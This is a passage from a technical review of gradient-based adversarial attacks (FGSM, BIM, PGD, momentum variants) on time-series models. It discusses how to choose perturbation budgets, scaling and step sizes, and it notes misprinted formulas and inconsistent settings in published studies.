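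Su and colleagues describe an attack by Shen and Li that replaces BIM's clipping with a comparison of cosine similarity, a measure of whether two series have the same shape regardless of scale. The attack uses whichever of $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ and the unclipped change leaves the series most similar to the original. As Su and colleagues write the rule, it can keep an unclipped change larger than $\epsilon$, so unlike a projection, it doesn't guarantee that the change stays within the budget.

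### The random start

PGD changes only the first line of the algorithm. Instead of starting at zero, it draws each entry of the perturbation at random from the allowed range:

$$\delta^{(0)}_{d,t} \sim \operatorname{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\ \epsilon).$$

PGD with a random start uses the same gradient, sign step and clipping as BIM. The random start moves the attack away from a clean window where the gradient is zero, as it is when the label is the model's own forecast. It can also lead the attack to a different peak in the loss.

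Suppose the loss for one reading has a low peak at $\delta = 0.03$, a higher peak at $-0.08$ and a valley between them at $-0.02$, and that $\epsilon = 0.1$. BIM starts at zero, to the right of the valley, so with small steps it always climbs the low peak. PGD starts to the left of the valley in 40% of runs and climbs the higher peak in those runs. If the two peaks swapped heights, BIM would find the higher one every time, and PGD would find it in only 60% of runs.

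Su and colleagues describe PGD as stronger and more reliable than BIM. The example shows that this isn't always true for a single random start on a single window, but running PGD from several starts and keeping the worst result makes it much less dependent on luck. A random start can also put a reading on the wrong side of its clean value. A reading that starts 0.09 below its clean value has to move 0.19 to reach the upper bound, whereas no reading in BIM has to move more than 0.10, so PGD may need larger steps or more of them.

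### What one run costs

FGSM needs one gradient per window, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. BIM and PGD need $K$ gradients. Mode and Hoque used 200 steps on the household electricity data, so BIM took about 200 times as much computation as FGSM. An attacker can process many windows in parallel, but the steps for any one window have to run in order, because each gradient depends on the result of the previous step.

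The delay matters most for an attack on live data. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues note that FGSM can generate adversarial series in real time, while BIM is time-consuming. In the phone data, a new window begins every 1.28 seconds. If one gradient took 10 milliseconds, FGSM would keep up, but BIM with 200 steps would need 2 seconds per window and would fall behind.

The time needed to compute each gradient depends on the type of model and the length of the window. A recurrent network, such as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes the time steps one after another, and backpropagation goes through them one at a time in reverse. Mode and Hoque's LSTM for aircraft engines read windows of 80 time steps, so each layer needed 160 sequential stages per gradient, or 16,000 for BIM with 100 steps. Doubling the window's length doubles this number, and a parallel processor can't run a layer's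 stages at the same time.

Doubling the window length also about doubles the computation in a convolutional network, but the network can process different parts of the window at the same time. A standard transformer compares every time step with every other, so doubling the window quadruples that part of the computation. Some transformers for time series reduce this computation by grouping neighbouring readings into patches.

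Longer windows also take more memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results from the forward pass. Running more attack steps doesn't increase memory use, since the attacker can discard those results after computing each gradient.

### One name for several attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general optimisation method, much older than adversarial attacks. It takes a step along the gradient and projects the result back into the allowed set. The word "descent" fits an attack only if we think of the attacker as minimising the negative loss. BIM also projects after each step, so the word "projected" doesn't distinguish it from PGD.

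In the attack that Mądry and colleagues introduced, the step depends on the norm used for the budget. An L-infinity budget uses the sign step, for the same reason as in FGSM. An L2 budget uses a step of length $\alpha$ along the gradient, $\alpha\, g / \|g\|_2$. CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, changes both the step and the projection when the user selects a norm. It does not allow PGD with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, because the corresponding step would change only one entry at a time.

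CleverHans uses the same code for BIM and PGD, with a random-start option that is on by default. The PyTorch library torchattacks also uses a random start by default in its PGD. Its documentation specifies images with values from 0 to 1, so standardised sensor windows don't meet its requirements because they contain negative values.

Papers on time series use the names in different ways:

| Source | Name | Starting point | Usual name for this attack |
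|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and Hoque | BIM, iterative FGSM | Clean window | BIM |
| *GENADA* | iFGSM | Clean window | BIM |
| Chen and Yan | PGD | Clean window | BIM, but without a stated limit of $\epsilon$ |
| Su and colleagues | PGD | Random | PGD |
| Tariq and colleagues | PGD | Random, with restarts | PGD or restarted PGD |

Chen and Yan's version differs from BIM in that its update formula contains no $\epsilon$. They describe clipping to the range from 0 to 1, which is the range of their vibration data. Repeated steps can therefore move a reading further than a single FGSM step. By their formula for the ratio of signal energy to perturbation energy, the untargeted iterative attack on one convolutional network used roughly ten times as much perturbation energy as FGSM, even though BIM is claimed to stay closer to the original.

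Tariq and colleagues say that PGD differs from BIM in its random start and random restarts. They report a step size of 0.1 and 40 steps for their experiments on anomaly detectors, but the main text doesn't give the number of restarts. Their results could come from one run per window or from the worst of several runs, which would be a stronger attack but take more computation.

### A misprint in a published algorithm

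The BIM algorithm in Mode and Hoque's paper on forecasting contains an error that would make the attack almost useless if a programmer copied it. They write $X$ for the clean series, $X'$ for the perturbed one and $\eta$ for the latest step. The algorithm computes the gradient at $X'$, as it should, but then adds the step to the clean series:

$$\text{printed: } X' = X + \eta, \qquad \text{correct: } X' = X' + \eta.$$

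In the printed version, each step discards the previous ones, so a reading is never more than $\alpha$ from its clean value and the clipping to $\epsilon$ has no effect. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the attack would use at most 1/200 of its perturbation budget, even after 200 steps.

Their results make it very unlikely that they ran the printed version. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.2$ cut the convolutional network's household forecast for one hour from 2.10 to 1.36 kW, while BIM cut the forecast for the same hour to 0.37 kW. If BIM had done this with changes of 0.001, the forecast would have had to respond more than 400 times as strongly, per unit of change, as it did to FGSM.

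Mode and Hoque's paper on aircraft engines, from the same month, prints the correct update, as does the earlier algorithm by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. Mode and Hoque's published code also provides indirect evidence. An automatically generated summary of that code, kandi's *adversarial-MTSR*, mentions a function that performs a PGD attack and another that lists the files in CleverHans. CleverHans adds each step to the current perturbed input, so an attack run through it would not have the error. The summary doesn't show which function produced the published figures.

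*RES-HD* (2022), a paper on defending fault-diagnosis models, has the same error in its printed BIM formula. The formula computes the gradient at the clean series and adds the step to that series, so every iteration gives the same result as FGSM with a budget of $\alpha$. Since the paper sets $\alpha = \epsilon / K$, increasing the number of steps $K$ would make the attack weaker.

### Adding momentum

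Recent comparisons often include a variant of BIM called the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), or MIM for short. Instead of following the sign of the latest gradient, it follows the sign of a running total of past gradients. With $g^{(k)}$ for the gradient at step $k$, the update is

$$m^{(k+1)} = \mu\, m^{(k)} + \frac{g^{(k)}}{\|g^{(k)}\|_1}, \qquad \delta^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(m^{(k+1)})\big).$$

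The total $m$ starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries stops a single large gradient from dominating. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much past gradients count. With $\mu = 0$ the method is BIM, and with $\mu = 1$ all the gradients so far have equal weight. Each step needs one gradient, so it takes almost the same amount of computation as a BIM step.

Su and colleagues build their forecasting attack on momentum, which they say steadies the attack's direction and helps it leave poor local peaks. They also say that Dong and colleagues designed it to make adversarial examples transfer better between models. The formula printed by Su and colleagues takes the sign of the old total, $m^{(k)}$, which is zero at the first step. Taken literally, the formula would leave the window unchanged at that step, so only $K - 1$ steps would have any effect.

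Momentum can also slow an attack down. In the six-reading window, the gradient for the third reading of channel 1 is positive for two steps before its sign changes. With $\mu = 1$, the first two gradients outweigh the next two, so the reading keeps rising and reaches +0.10 after four steps. The loss has then risen by 0.205, the same as under FGSM and less than the 0.215 under BIM.

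## Choosing epsilon when channels have different units

Image attacks often use a budget of 8/255. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this lets each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The same budget can be used across image data sets because all pixels share a range and people can see whether the change is noticeable.

Sensor readings have no common range and no agreed size at which a change becomes visible. One channel may run from −2 to 2 g and another from −10 to 40 °C, and whether a change shows up in a plot depends on the scale of the axis. Chen and Yan reject the usual measures of image and audio distortion because people can't interpret a vibration signal by eye or ear the way they can interpret a picture or speech.

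A researcher therefore has to choose a scale for measuring changes as well as a number on that scale. Two invented channels show how much the scale matters:

| | Accelerometer | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 g | 20 °C |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 g | 5 °C |
| Range in the training data | −2 to 2 g | −10 to 40 °C |
| $\epsilon = 0.1$ in standardised units | 0.04 g | 0.5 °C |
| $\epsilon = 0.1$ after scaling the range to 0–1 | 0.4 g | 5 °C |

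### One epsilon in standardised units

When a researcher standardises each channel with the training data's mean and standard deviation, a budget of $\epsilon$ allows a physical change of up to $\epsilon\sigma_d$ in channel $d$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ g for the accelerometer and $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ °C for the thermometer.

Tariq and colleagues set epsilon to 0.1 in their attacks on anomaly detectors and wrote that standardising the data justified this value. Standardising makes 0.1 equal to a tenth of a standard deviation in every channel, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.1 over 0.03 or 0.3. The standard deviation of a temperature channel measures how much the temperature varies, which has little to do with how accurate the thermometer is. A change of 0.5 °C may be within the normal error of a cheap sensor but fifty times the error of a laboratory instrument.

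Some models standardise each window with its own mean and standard deviation, so the same $\epsilon$ allows larger physical changes in windows with larger standard deviations. If the accelerometer's standard deviation is 0.4 g while a person walks and 0.01 g while the person sits, $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows changes of up to 0.04 g during walking and 0.001 g during sitting.

Per-window scaling also makes some attacks impossible to carry out. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier that helps operators at CERN align crystals in the Large Hadron Collider. The classifier reads two channels from monitors that measure radiation from stray particles. After per-window scaling, each channel has a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1. Raising a single scaled reading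 by 0.05 moves the mean away from 0, so no raw window could have produced the result.

When they attacked the scaled inputs directly, with one budget for both channels, the classifier appeared to withstand the attack on only 9.5% of windows. The figure rose to 76.7% when they passed the attacked windows through the real preprocessing and counted only changes that their limits on the raw signal allowed. Part of the gap came from padding, because the classifier fills short windows with zeros and the direct attack could change those zeros. To fix this, they put the scaling inside the model, perturbed the raw readings and computed the gradient through the scaling step. Scaling with fixed training statistics avoids the problem with the mean and standard deviation, since every change in standardised units then corresponds to one change in raw units.

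Zhang and colleagues multiply $\epsilon$ by the variance of the input to make budgets comparable across series of different scales. If the input is already standardised, the variance is 1 and this changes nothing. On raw data, the budget depends on the unit of measurement, because variance has squared units. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the thermometer's variance of 25 in Celsius gives a budget of 6.25 °C. In Fahrenheit, the standard deviation is 9 and the variance is 81, so the budget is 20.25 °F, equivalent to a change of 11.25 °C. Multiplying by the standard deviation instead would give a budget equivalent to 1.25 °C in either unit.

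### One epsilon after min-max scaling

Min-max scaling maps the smallest training value of each channel to 0 and the largest to 1:

$$x_{d,t} \leftarrow \frac{x_{d,t} - \min_d}{\max_d - \min_d}.$$

The budget is now a share of the channel's range. Both example channels have a range ten standard deviations wide, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows a change ten times as large as it does in standardised units.

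The range depends on the two most extreme readings, which may be errors. If the thermometer once recorded 90 °C because of a fault, its range doubles from 50 to 100 °C and so does the physical budget. In a long recording, the same fault would hardly affect the standard deviation.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) scaled household electricity data to run from 0 to 1 and attacked it with $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.25. They scaled hard disk sensor data to run from 0 to 255 and used $\epsilon$ from 3 to 11. The disk values of $\epsilon$ are smaller relative to the data's range, covering 1.2% to 4.3% of it, compared with 5% to 25% for the electricity data.

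They had also tried $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2 on the disk data. The forecasting error rose by less than 5%, and they concluded that the model was inherently robust to small perturbations. The scale of the data is a simpler explanation. The disk data run from 0 to 255, so those budgets allow changes of only 0.02% to 0.08% of the range. On the electricity data, the same budgets allow changes of 5% to 20% of the range.

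### Clipping to a valid range

Image attacks also clip every pixel to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A limit on the value itself, rather than on how much the attack changes it, is called a box constraint. Tariq and colleagues say that time series have no box constraints because their range varies. That is true of time series in general, but a particular sensor usually has a lowest and a highest value it can report.

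If channel $d$ can report values from $L_d$ to $U_d$, the attacker can apply both limits in one clipping step. The perturbed reading must lie between

$$\max(x_{d,t} - \epsilon,\ L_d) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(x_{d,t} + \epsilon,\ U_d).$$

If epsilon is 0.1 and values are clipped to the range 0 to 1, a reading of 0.97 can fall by 0.1 but rise by only 0.03. An electricity meter that reads zero because the appliance is off can only go up, so a step that would lower the reading does not change it.

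In standardised units, the box has different limits in each channel. A humidity sensor that reports 0% to 100%, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15%, has limits of $(0-60)/15 = -4$ and $(100-60)/15 \approx 2.67$. Keeping an image library's default limits of 0 and 1 would be a serious mistake, because clipping alone would raise every below-average reading to the average.

Clipping min-max scaled data to $[0, 1]$ can cause a milder form of the same problem, because the limits come from the training data and later readings may exceed them. For example, if the thermometer shows 44 °C, the scaled reading is 1.08. Clipping lowers it to 1, a change of 4 °C, even with a budget of zero. It is better to clip to the sensor's measuring range than to the range of the training data.

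Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, scaled their data to run from −1 to 1, clipped to that range and set $\epsilon$ to 0.5, a quarter of the range. In the experiments with this setting, the classifiers took as input 45 statistics calculated from each window, not the sensor values themselves. An attack on such statistics can produce combinations that no window could have, such as a minimum above the maximum, so $\epsilon$ and the clipping do not measure how far an attacker would have to change the accelerometer's readings.

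### A percentage of each reading

Su and colleagues limit the change to 10% of each value, so that $|\delta_{d,t}| \le 0.1\,|x_{d,t}|$. This looks independent of units, but it depends on where the scale has its zero:

| The same temperature | 10% of the reading | Equivalent change in °C |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 2 °C | 2 |
| 68 °F | 6.8 °F | 3.8 |
| 293 K | 29.3 K | 29.3 |

If epsilon is 10% of the reading, an attacker can't change a temperature of 0 °C recorded in Celsius, but can change the same temperature recorded in kelvin by about 27 degrees. A percentage makes more sense for quantities whose zero means "none", such as power or flow, and for instruments whose makers state accuracy as a percentage of the reading. Even then, the attacker can't change a reading of zero, such as the power draw of an idle machine.

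On standardised data, zero is the channel's average, so a percentage budget is zero for an average reading and grows with distance from the average. At 10%, the thermometer's average reading of 20 °C can't change, but a reading of 25 °C can change by 0.5 °C and one of 30 °C by 1 °C. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the mean budget is 0.08 standard deviations, close to a uniform budget of 0.1.

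The errors that Su and colleagues report suggest that they used standardised values. One of their data sets records road occupancy, the fraction of time that vehicles cover a detector. Before any attack, their four models had mean squared errors between 0.41 and 0.69 on this data set. In raw units, those would be typical errors of 0.64 to 0.83 on a quantity that can't exceed 1, and any reasonable forecaster does much better.

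Their printed formula, however, works only for positive values. It sets the single-step perturbation to $\epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g) \cdot x$, but the last factor should be $|x|$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a reading of −1 and a positive gradient give a perturbation of −0.1, which lowers the loss. Standardising makes below-average readings negative, so the printed formula would move many readings the wrong way. Their own attack has the same factor in its printed update, yet it raised the error of every model on every data set, so their code probably handles the sign correctly.

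### A separate epsilon for each channel

A more direct method is to give each channel its own limit $\epsilon_d$ in physical units and base it on what is known about the sensor. The attacker can write the perturbation as

$$\delta_{d,t} = \epsilon_d\, u_{d,t}, \qquad |u_{d,t}| \le 1,$$

and run the attack on $u$ with a single budget of 1. Because $\epsilon_d$ is positive, it doesn't change the sign of any slope. FGSM then moves each reading by its own channel's $\epsilon_d$, and an iterative attack with step size $\alpha$ on $u$ moves it by $\alpha\epsilon_d$ at each step.

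Fink and colleagues used this approach because the attack libraries they ran, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, use one epsilon for the whole input. They point out that a single bound in raw units affects low-variance channels the most. A bound of 0.1 in raw units is a quarter of a standard deviation for the example accelerometer but a fiftieth for the thermometer.

Their limit has two parts, one for disturbances that reach both monitors together, since both respond to the same particle beam, and one for electronic noise in each monitor. In their main experiment, these were 0.10 and 0.02 times the channel's standard deviation in the window, for a total of 0.12. They based the values on noise recorded in normal operation, as a cautious upper bound on plausible fluctuations. This justification is much better than most studies give, but multiplying by the window's standard deviation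 raises the limit whenever the signal varies more, and electronic noise does not necessarily grow with the signal.

For random noise, the limit can be a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. Three standard deviations cover 99.7% of normally distributed noise. If the noise in the example accelerometer has a standard deviation of 0.005 g, the limit is 0.015 g, or 0.0375 in standardised units. In a phone window of 768 readings, noise of this kind would still exceed the limit about twice on average.

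Epsilon can also be set from a sensor's calibration tolerance. If a thermometer's maker guarantees readings to within 0.5 °C, a budget of 0.5 °C tests whether the model can tolerate errors as large as those the sensor may make. The test is harsher than a real calibration error because a gradient-sign attack can raise one reading and lower the next, while a calibration error tends to shift many readings in the same direction.

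These limits suit a study of reliability. An attacker who controls the link between sensor and model can change readings by far more than the sensor's noise. The limit then depends on what an operator or automatic check would notice, so a researcher studying such an attacker has to specify that check.

### A limit on the whole window

*When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a paper on quantum classifiers, sets an L2 budget by multiplying a per-entry limit, $\kappa$, by the square root of the number of entries. For a window of phone sensor data with $\kappa = 0.1$, the budget is 2.77, which is the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every entry by 0.1.

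The paper also relates this budget to natural noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of $\kappa$ has an L2 norm close to $\kappa\sqrt{n}$ when $n$, the number of readings in the window, is large. In the phone example, about 95% of noisy windows would have norms between 2.63 and 2.91. A detector that checks only the total size couldn't distinguish a perturbation with a norm of 2.77 from noise, but one that checks individual readings could, because an L2 budget lets the attacker put the whole change into a single reading.

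Chen and Yan use a signal-to-noise ratio. They divide the sum of the squared signal values by the sum of the squared changes and take the logarithm to base 10. In standardised units the squared signal averages 1 over the training data, so changing every reading by 0.1 gives a ratio of $1/0.01 = 100$. Its logarithm is 2, which is equivalent to 20 decibels.

This ratio has the same weakness as a percentage budget. Chen and Yan scaled their vibration signals to run from 0 to 1, so zero is no longer at the centre of the vibration. Suppose a scaled signal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its squared values average $0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26$. Changing every reading by 0.07 gives a ratio of 53, whose logarithm is 1.72, the same figure they report for FGSM on most of their models. Subtracting the mean first lowers the ratio to 2 and its logarithm to 0.31. They interpret the measure as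 the energy an attacker must add to the vibration, but a constant offset contributes nothing to that energy.

The ratio is a worse limit when channels have different units. In a raw window with both example channels and a temperature of 20 °C, the thermometer contributes $20^2 = 400$ to the signal's energy at each time step, and the accelerometer contributes about 0.16. A required ratio of 100 then allows squared changes of about 4 per step. The attacker could apply all of this to the accelerometer and shift its reading by 2 g, or five standard deviations, at every step. Researchers who use this kind of limit should standardise the channels first or set one limit per channel.

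### Channels that cannot take small changes

Some channels in industrial data do not measure a continuous quantity, and no choice of $\epsilon$ makes the ordinary sign step suitable for them.

Suppose a binary channel records whether a valve is closed (0) or open (1), and the valve is open 10% of the time. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. A budget of 0.1 in standardised units changes the state by 0.03, so the model receives 0.03 or 0.97, which no controller sends. Rounding to the nearest valid state removes the change. Flipping the state requires a change of 3.3 standard deviations, far above any budget sensible for the other channels.

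The simplest solution is to set the perturbation to zero on these channels and attack the rest. If the attacker could really falsify a valve state, a separate limit on the number of flips makes more sense. The gradient can suggest which ones to try. With raw values of 0 and 1, the estimated gain from flipping a reading is

$$g_{d,t}\,(1 - 2x_{d,t}),$$

which is the slope when the valve is closed and minus the slope when it is open. The estimate covers a large jump, so the attacker should run the model on the most promising flips to check them.

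**Counters.** A count of pump starts takes only whole numbers and never falls unless someone resets it. If its standard deviation is 400, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations allows a change of 40 starts, which survives rounding. If the standard deviation is 4, the same budget allows a change of 0.4, which rounding removes. In the first case, a sign step can add 40 at one time step and subtract 40 at the next, which can make the count fall. The attacker has to prevent this or leave the channel unchanged.

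**Nearly constant channels.** A supply voltage may stay at 5 V with a standard deviation of 0.001 V. A budget of 0.1 in standardised units is then 0.0001 V, which is too small to register on a meter that records in steps of 0.01 V. A budget of 0.05 V in raw units is too large, because it can give the model a value 50 standard deviations from the mean.

If a channel never changes in training, its standard deviation is zero and the scaling formula divides by zero. Common software replaces the zero with 1. The channel's scaled input is then always 0 during training, so the weights that multiply it get no gradient and may keep their random starting values. An attack that changes the channel at test time exploits those untrained weights, and the resulting errors are weak evidence of how the model responds to the sensors it uses. It is better to remove such channels before training, or at least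 exclude them from the attack.

### Published budgets compared

The last column below converts each study's budget into the largest change it would allow on the example thermometer.

| Study | Budget | Scaling | Stated reason | Change on the thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | 0.1 | As supplied in the data archive | Heuristic, following image papers | 0.5 °C if standardised |
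| Mode and Hoque | 0.2 | "Normalised", probably min-max | None | 10 °C (1 °C if standardised) |
| Tariq and colleagues | 0.1 | Standardised | The data are standardised | 0.5 °C |
| Su and colleagues | 10% of each value | Probably standardised | To keep changes imperceptible | 0 °C at 20 °C, 1 °C at 30 °C |
| Krishan and colleagues, electricity | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0 to 1 | None | 2.5 to 12.5 °C |
| Krishan and colleagues, disks | 3 to 11 | 0 to 255 | Smaller values had little effect | 0.6 to 2.2 °C |
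| Sah and Ghasemzadeh | 0.5 | −1 to 1, on computed statistics | The range of the data | 12.5 °C, for a statistic with the same range |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.25 to 1, times the variance | Depends on the input | To compare series of different scales | 1.25 to 5 °C if standardised, 6.25 to 25 °C if raw |
| Fink and colleagues | 0.12 times the standard deviation | Per window | Measured noise | 0.6 °C if the window's standard deviation is 5 °C |

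The entry for Mode and Hoque is inferred from the normalised stock prices they quote. With and without attacks, these all lie between 0.55 and 0.98, which fits min-max scaling better than standardising. If they used min-max scaling, their attack could move each reading by a fifth of its channel's range.

A budget written as 0.1 can thus mean 0.5 °C, 5 °C or nothing at all. Even with identical scaling, equal epsilons allow different total changes when the windows differ in size. With an epsilon of 0.1, FGSM changes a series of 24 readings by an L2 norm of 0.49 and a phone window of 768 readings by 2.77. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues gave this as the likely reason short series were harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues vary the total separately by limiting the share of time steps the attacker may change as well as the size of each change.

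### Why a curve is better than one value

No single $\epsilon$ is right for sensor data, so a researcher can run the attack at several values and plot accuracy or error against $\epsilon$. If the researcher also reports each channel's standard deviation or range, readers can find the result at the $\epsilon$ that matches their own sensor's noise or tolerance.

A curve can also show that a comparison depends on the budget. Fink and colleagues tested their original classifier and a version that they had trained further on attacked windows:

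| Total budget, in standard deviations | Original model | After further training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 0.4 |
| 0.06 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 4.7 |
| 0.12 | 79.4% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| 0.24 | 39.2% | 57.8% | 18.6 |

A study that reported only the smallest budget would show a modest benefit from the extra training, and one that reported only the largest would show a benefit nearly four times as large. Because the table covers several budgets, it also shows roughly how large a change the model tolerates. By linear interpolation between the last two points, the original model's accuracy falls to 50% at a budget of about 0.21 standard deviations, while the retrained model's accuracy is still above 50% at 0.24.

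Comparisons between attacks also depend on which values of $\epsilon$ a study tests. Mode and Hoque plotted forecasting error against $\epsilon$ and found that larger budgets helped BIM much more than FGSM. Averaging over budgets hides this effect. Zhang and colleagues average their main results over 16 combinations of $\epsilon$ and the share of time steps attacked, but they also plot the error at different budgets.

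A curve can also reveal a faulty attack. If the measured error falls as the budget grows, the attack is failing to find stronger perturbations that the budget allows. FGSM may be overshooting, or an iterative attack's steps may be too small or too few to reach the edge of the larger budget.

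## Choosing the step size and the number of steps

Unlike FGSM, BIM and PGD require a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $K$. Their product, $\alpha K$, is the attack's reach, the farthest one run can move a reading from its starting point before clipping. If the reach is too short, the attack can't use its whole budget and does less damage than it would with better settings.

### How far the steps have to go

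Suppose BIM has a budget of $\epsilon = 0.2$ but takes $K = 50$ steps of $\alpha = 0.001$. It can change each reading by at most $K\alpha = 0.05$, so clipping has no effect, and doubling the budget to 0.4 would produce the same perturbation. A researcher who raises $\epsilon$ but keeps $\alpha$ and $K$ fixed will see BIM's damage stop growing once $\epsilon$ exceeds $K\alpha$, and may wrongly conclude that the model is robust to large changes.

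When the reach equals $\epsilon$, as in Mode and Hoque's attack on the aircraft-engine models, BIM can bring a reading to the bound only if the reading's slope never changes sign. PGD's random start can put a reading at the wrong bound, $2\epsilon$ from the most harmful value. With a reach of $2\epsilon$, every reading can move from any start to either bound, so the attack can produce any combination of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ across the window. A larger reach leaves spare steps for readings whose slopes change sign on the way.

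The reach must be long enough for every channel in a multivariate window. The accelerometer and thermometer used earlier have limits of 0.04 g and 0.5 °C. If an attack on the raw readings takes 25 steps of 0.004, its reach is 0.1 in both channels. That is 2.5 times the accelerometer's limit but a fifth of the thermometer's, so the attack barely tests the thermometer. Setting each channel's step to the same fraction of its limit avoids this problem.

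### Rules for the step size

Most rules have the form $\alpha = c\,\epsilon/K$, which fixes the reach at $c\,\epsilon$ whatever the number of steps.

The rule with $c = 1$ is the most common in work on time series. *RES-HD* includes it in the definition of BIM, and Su and colleagues use it for every iterative attack they test. It is convenient because BIM then stays within the budget even without clipping. *GENADA* allows any step from $\epsilon/K$ to $\epsilon$, which makes $c = 1$ the minimum.

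*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) uses $c = 2$ for PGD with one random start, against software that steers robots on a shared grid. This is the smallest value that lets every reading move from one bound of the budget to the other. Researchers often credit Mądry and colleagues with $c = 2.5$. With 20 steps, each step is then $2.5\epsilon/20 = 0.125\epsilon$, so a reading that starts at the wrong bound reaches the other in 16 steps, leaving four.

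Library defaults fix $\alpha$ and $K$ without regard to $\epsilon$. The PGD attack in torchattacks takes 10 steps of 2/255 by default, which suits its default budget of 8/255 and gives $c = 2.5$. If a user changes only the budget, to 0.1, the 10 steps can move each value by at most 0.078, so the attack can't use the full budget even when it starts from the clean window.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.1$ for BIM and left its other settings at the CleverHans defaults, which they don't list. CleverHans releases from that period defaulted to 10 steps of 0.05. If those were the values used, the steps added up to 0.5, five times $\epsilon$, and each step was half of $\epsilon$. Defaults can change between releases, so a paper that relies on them should at least give the version number.

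Some papers leave out a setting. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) gives ranges for $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ but not the number of steps.

| Study | $\epsilon$ | $\alpha$ | $K$ | Reach | Reach divided by $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and Hoque, electricity and stock prices | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 1 |
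| Mode and Hoque, aircraft engines | 0.3 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.3 | 1 |
| *RES-HD* | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Su and colleagues (as shares of each reading) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| *GENADA* | 0.3 to 0.4 | $\epsilon/10$ to $\epsilon$ | 10 | $\epsilon$ to $10\epsilon$ | 1 to 10 |
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.05, if the default | 10, if the default | 0.5 | 5 |
| Tariq and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 40 |
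| Galib and Bashyal | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown |

The entries for Mode and Hoque's electricity study and *RES-HD* assume that the code added the steps together, as their misprinted formulas do not.

Half of these studies have a reach (step size times number of steps) of exactly $\epsilon$. At that reach, BIM and FGSM produce the same perturbation if no component of the gradient changes sign between steps. In Mode and Hoque's experiment on household electricity, BIM raised the LSTM's error by 22.9% and FGSM raised it by 12.3%, which means that many components must have changed sign. The perturbations to those readings ended up smaller than $\epsilon$, so BIM with a longer reach might have raised the error further.

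### How a short reach weakens PGD

A reach of $\epsilon$ puts PGD at a disadvantage to BIM that has nothing to do with the merits of a random start. Suppose that no slope changes sign, and measure each reading's displacement in the harmful direction. BIM starts every reading at 0 and moves it to $\epsilon$. PGD starts each reading at a random point between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$:

- Half the readings start between 0 and $\epsilon$. They reach the bound, and clipping stops them there.
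- The other half start between $-\epsilon$ and 0. Each of them moves by $\epsilon$ and ends somewhere between 0 and $\epsilon$, at $0.5\epsilon$ on average.

The mean final displacement is therefore $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$ times $\epsilon$. If the loss is close to linear, it rises in proportion to the displacement, so PGD should raise it about three quarters as much as BIM does.

The same argument works for other values. For a reach of $c\,\epsilon$ with $c$ between 0 and 2, a share $c/2$ of PGD's readings reach the bound, and the mean displacement is

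$$\epsilon\left(c - \frac{c^2}{4}\right).$$

| Reach | BIM's displacement | PGD's mean displacement | PGD readings that reach the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\epsilon$ | $0.50\epsilon$ | $0.44\epsilon$ | 25% |
| $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $0.75\epsilon$ | 50% |
| $1.5\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $0.94\epsilon$ | 75% |
| $2\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | 100% |

The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ and a single step of $\epsilon$ both give 0.75. Chance also has little effect, because a window has so many readings. In a phone window of 768 readings with equal slopes, the average displacement would fall between $0.73\epsilon$ and $0.77\epsilon$ in about 95% of runs.

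### Testing the three-quarters prediction

Su and colleagues' results are a good test because they ran BIM and PGD with a reach of exactly $\epsilon$. They attacked four forecasters: FreTS (a simple feed-forward network), SegRNN (recurrent), TimesNet (convolutional) and iTransformer (a transformer). The three data sets cover electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic. Su and colleagues don't compare the attacks this way, so the prediction of 0.75 and the ratios below are new calculations from their published figures. The middle columns give the rise in mean squared error.

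| Data set | Model | BIM | PGD | PGD divided by BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | FreTS | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.75 |
| Traffic | TimesNet | 3.8% | 2.8% | 0.74 |
| Traffic | iTransformer | 4.1% | 3.1% | 0.76 |
| Traffic | SegRNN | 0.3% | −0.8% | – |
| Transformers | FreTS | 7.1% | 5.1% | 0.72 |
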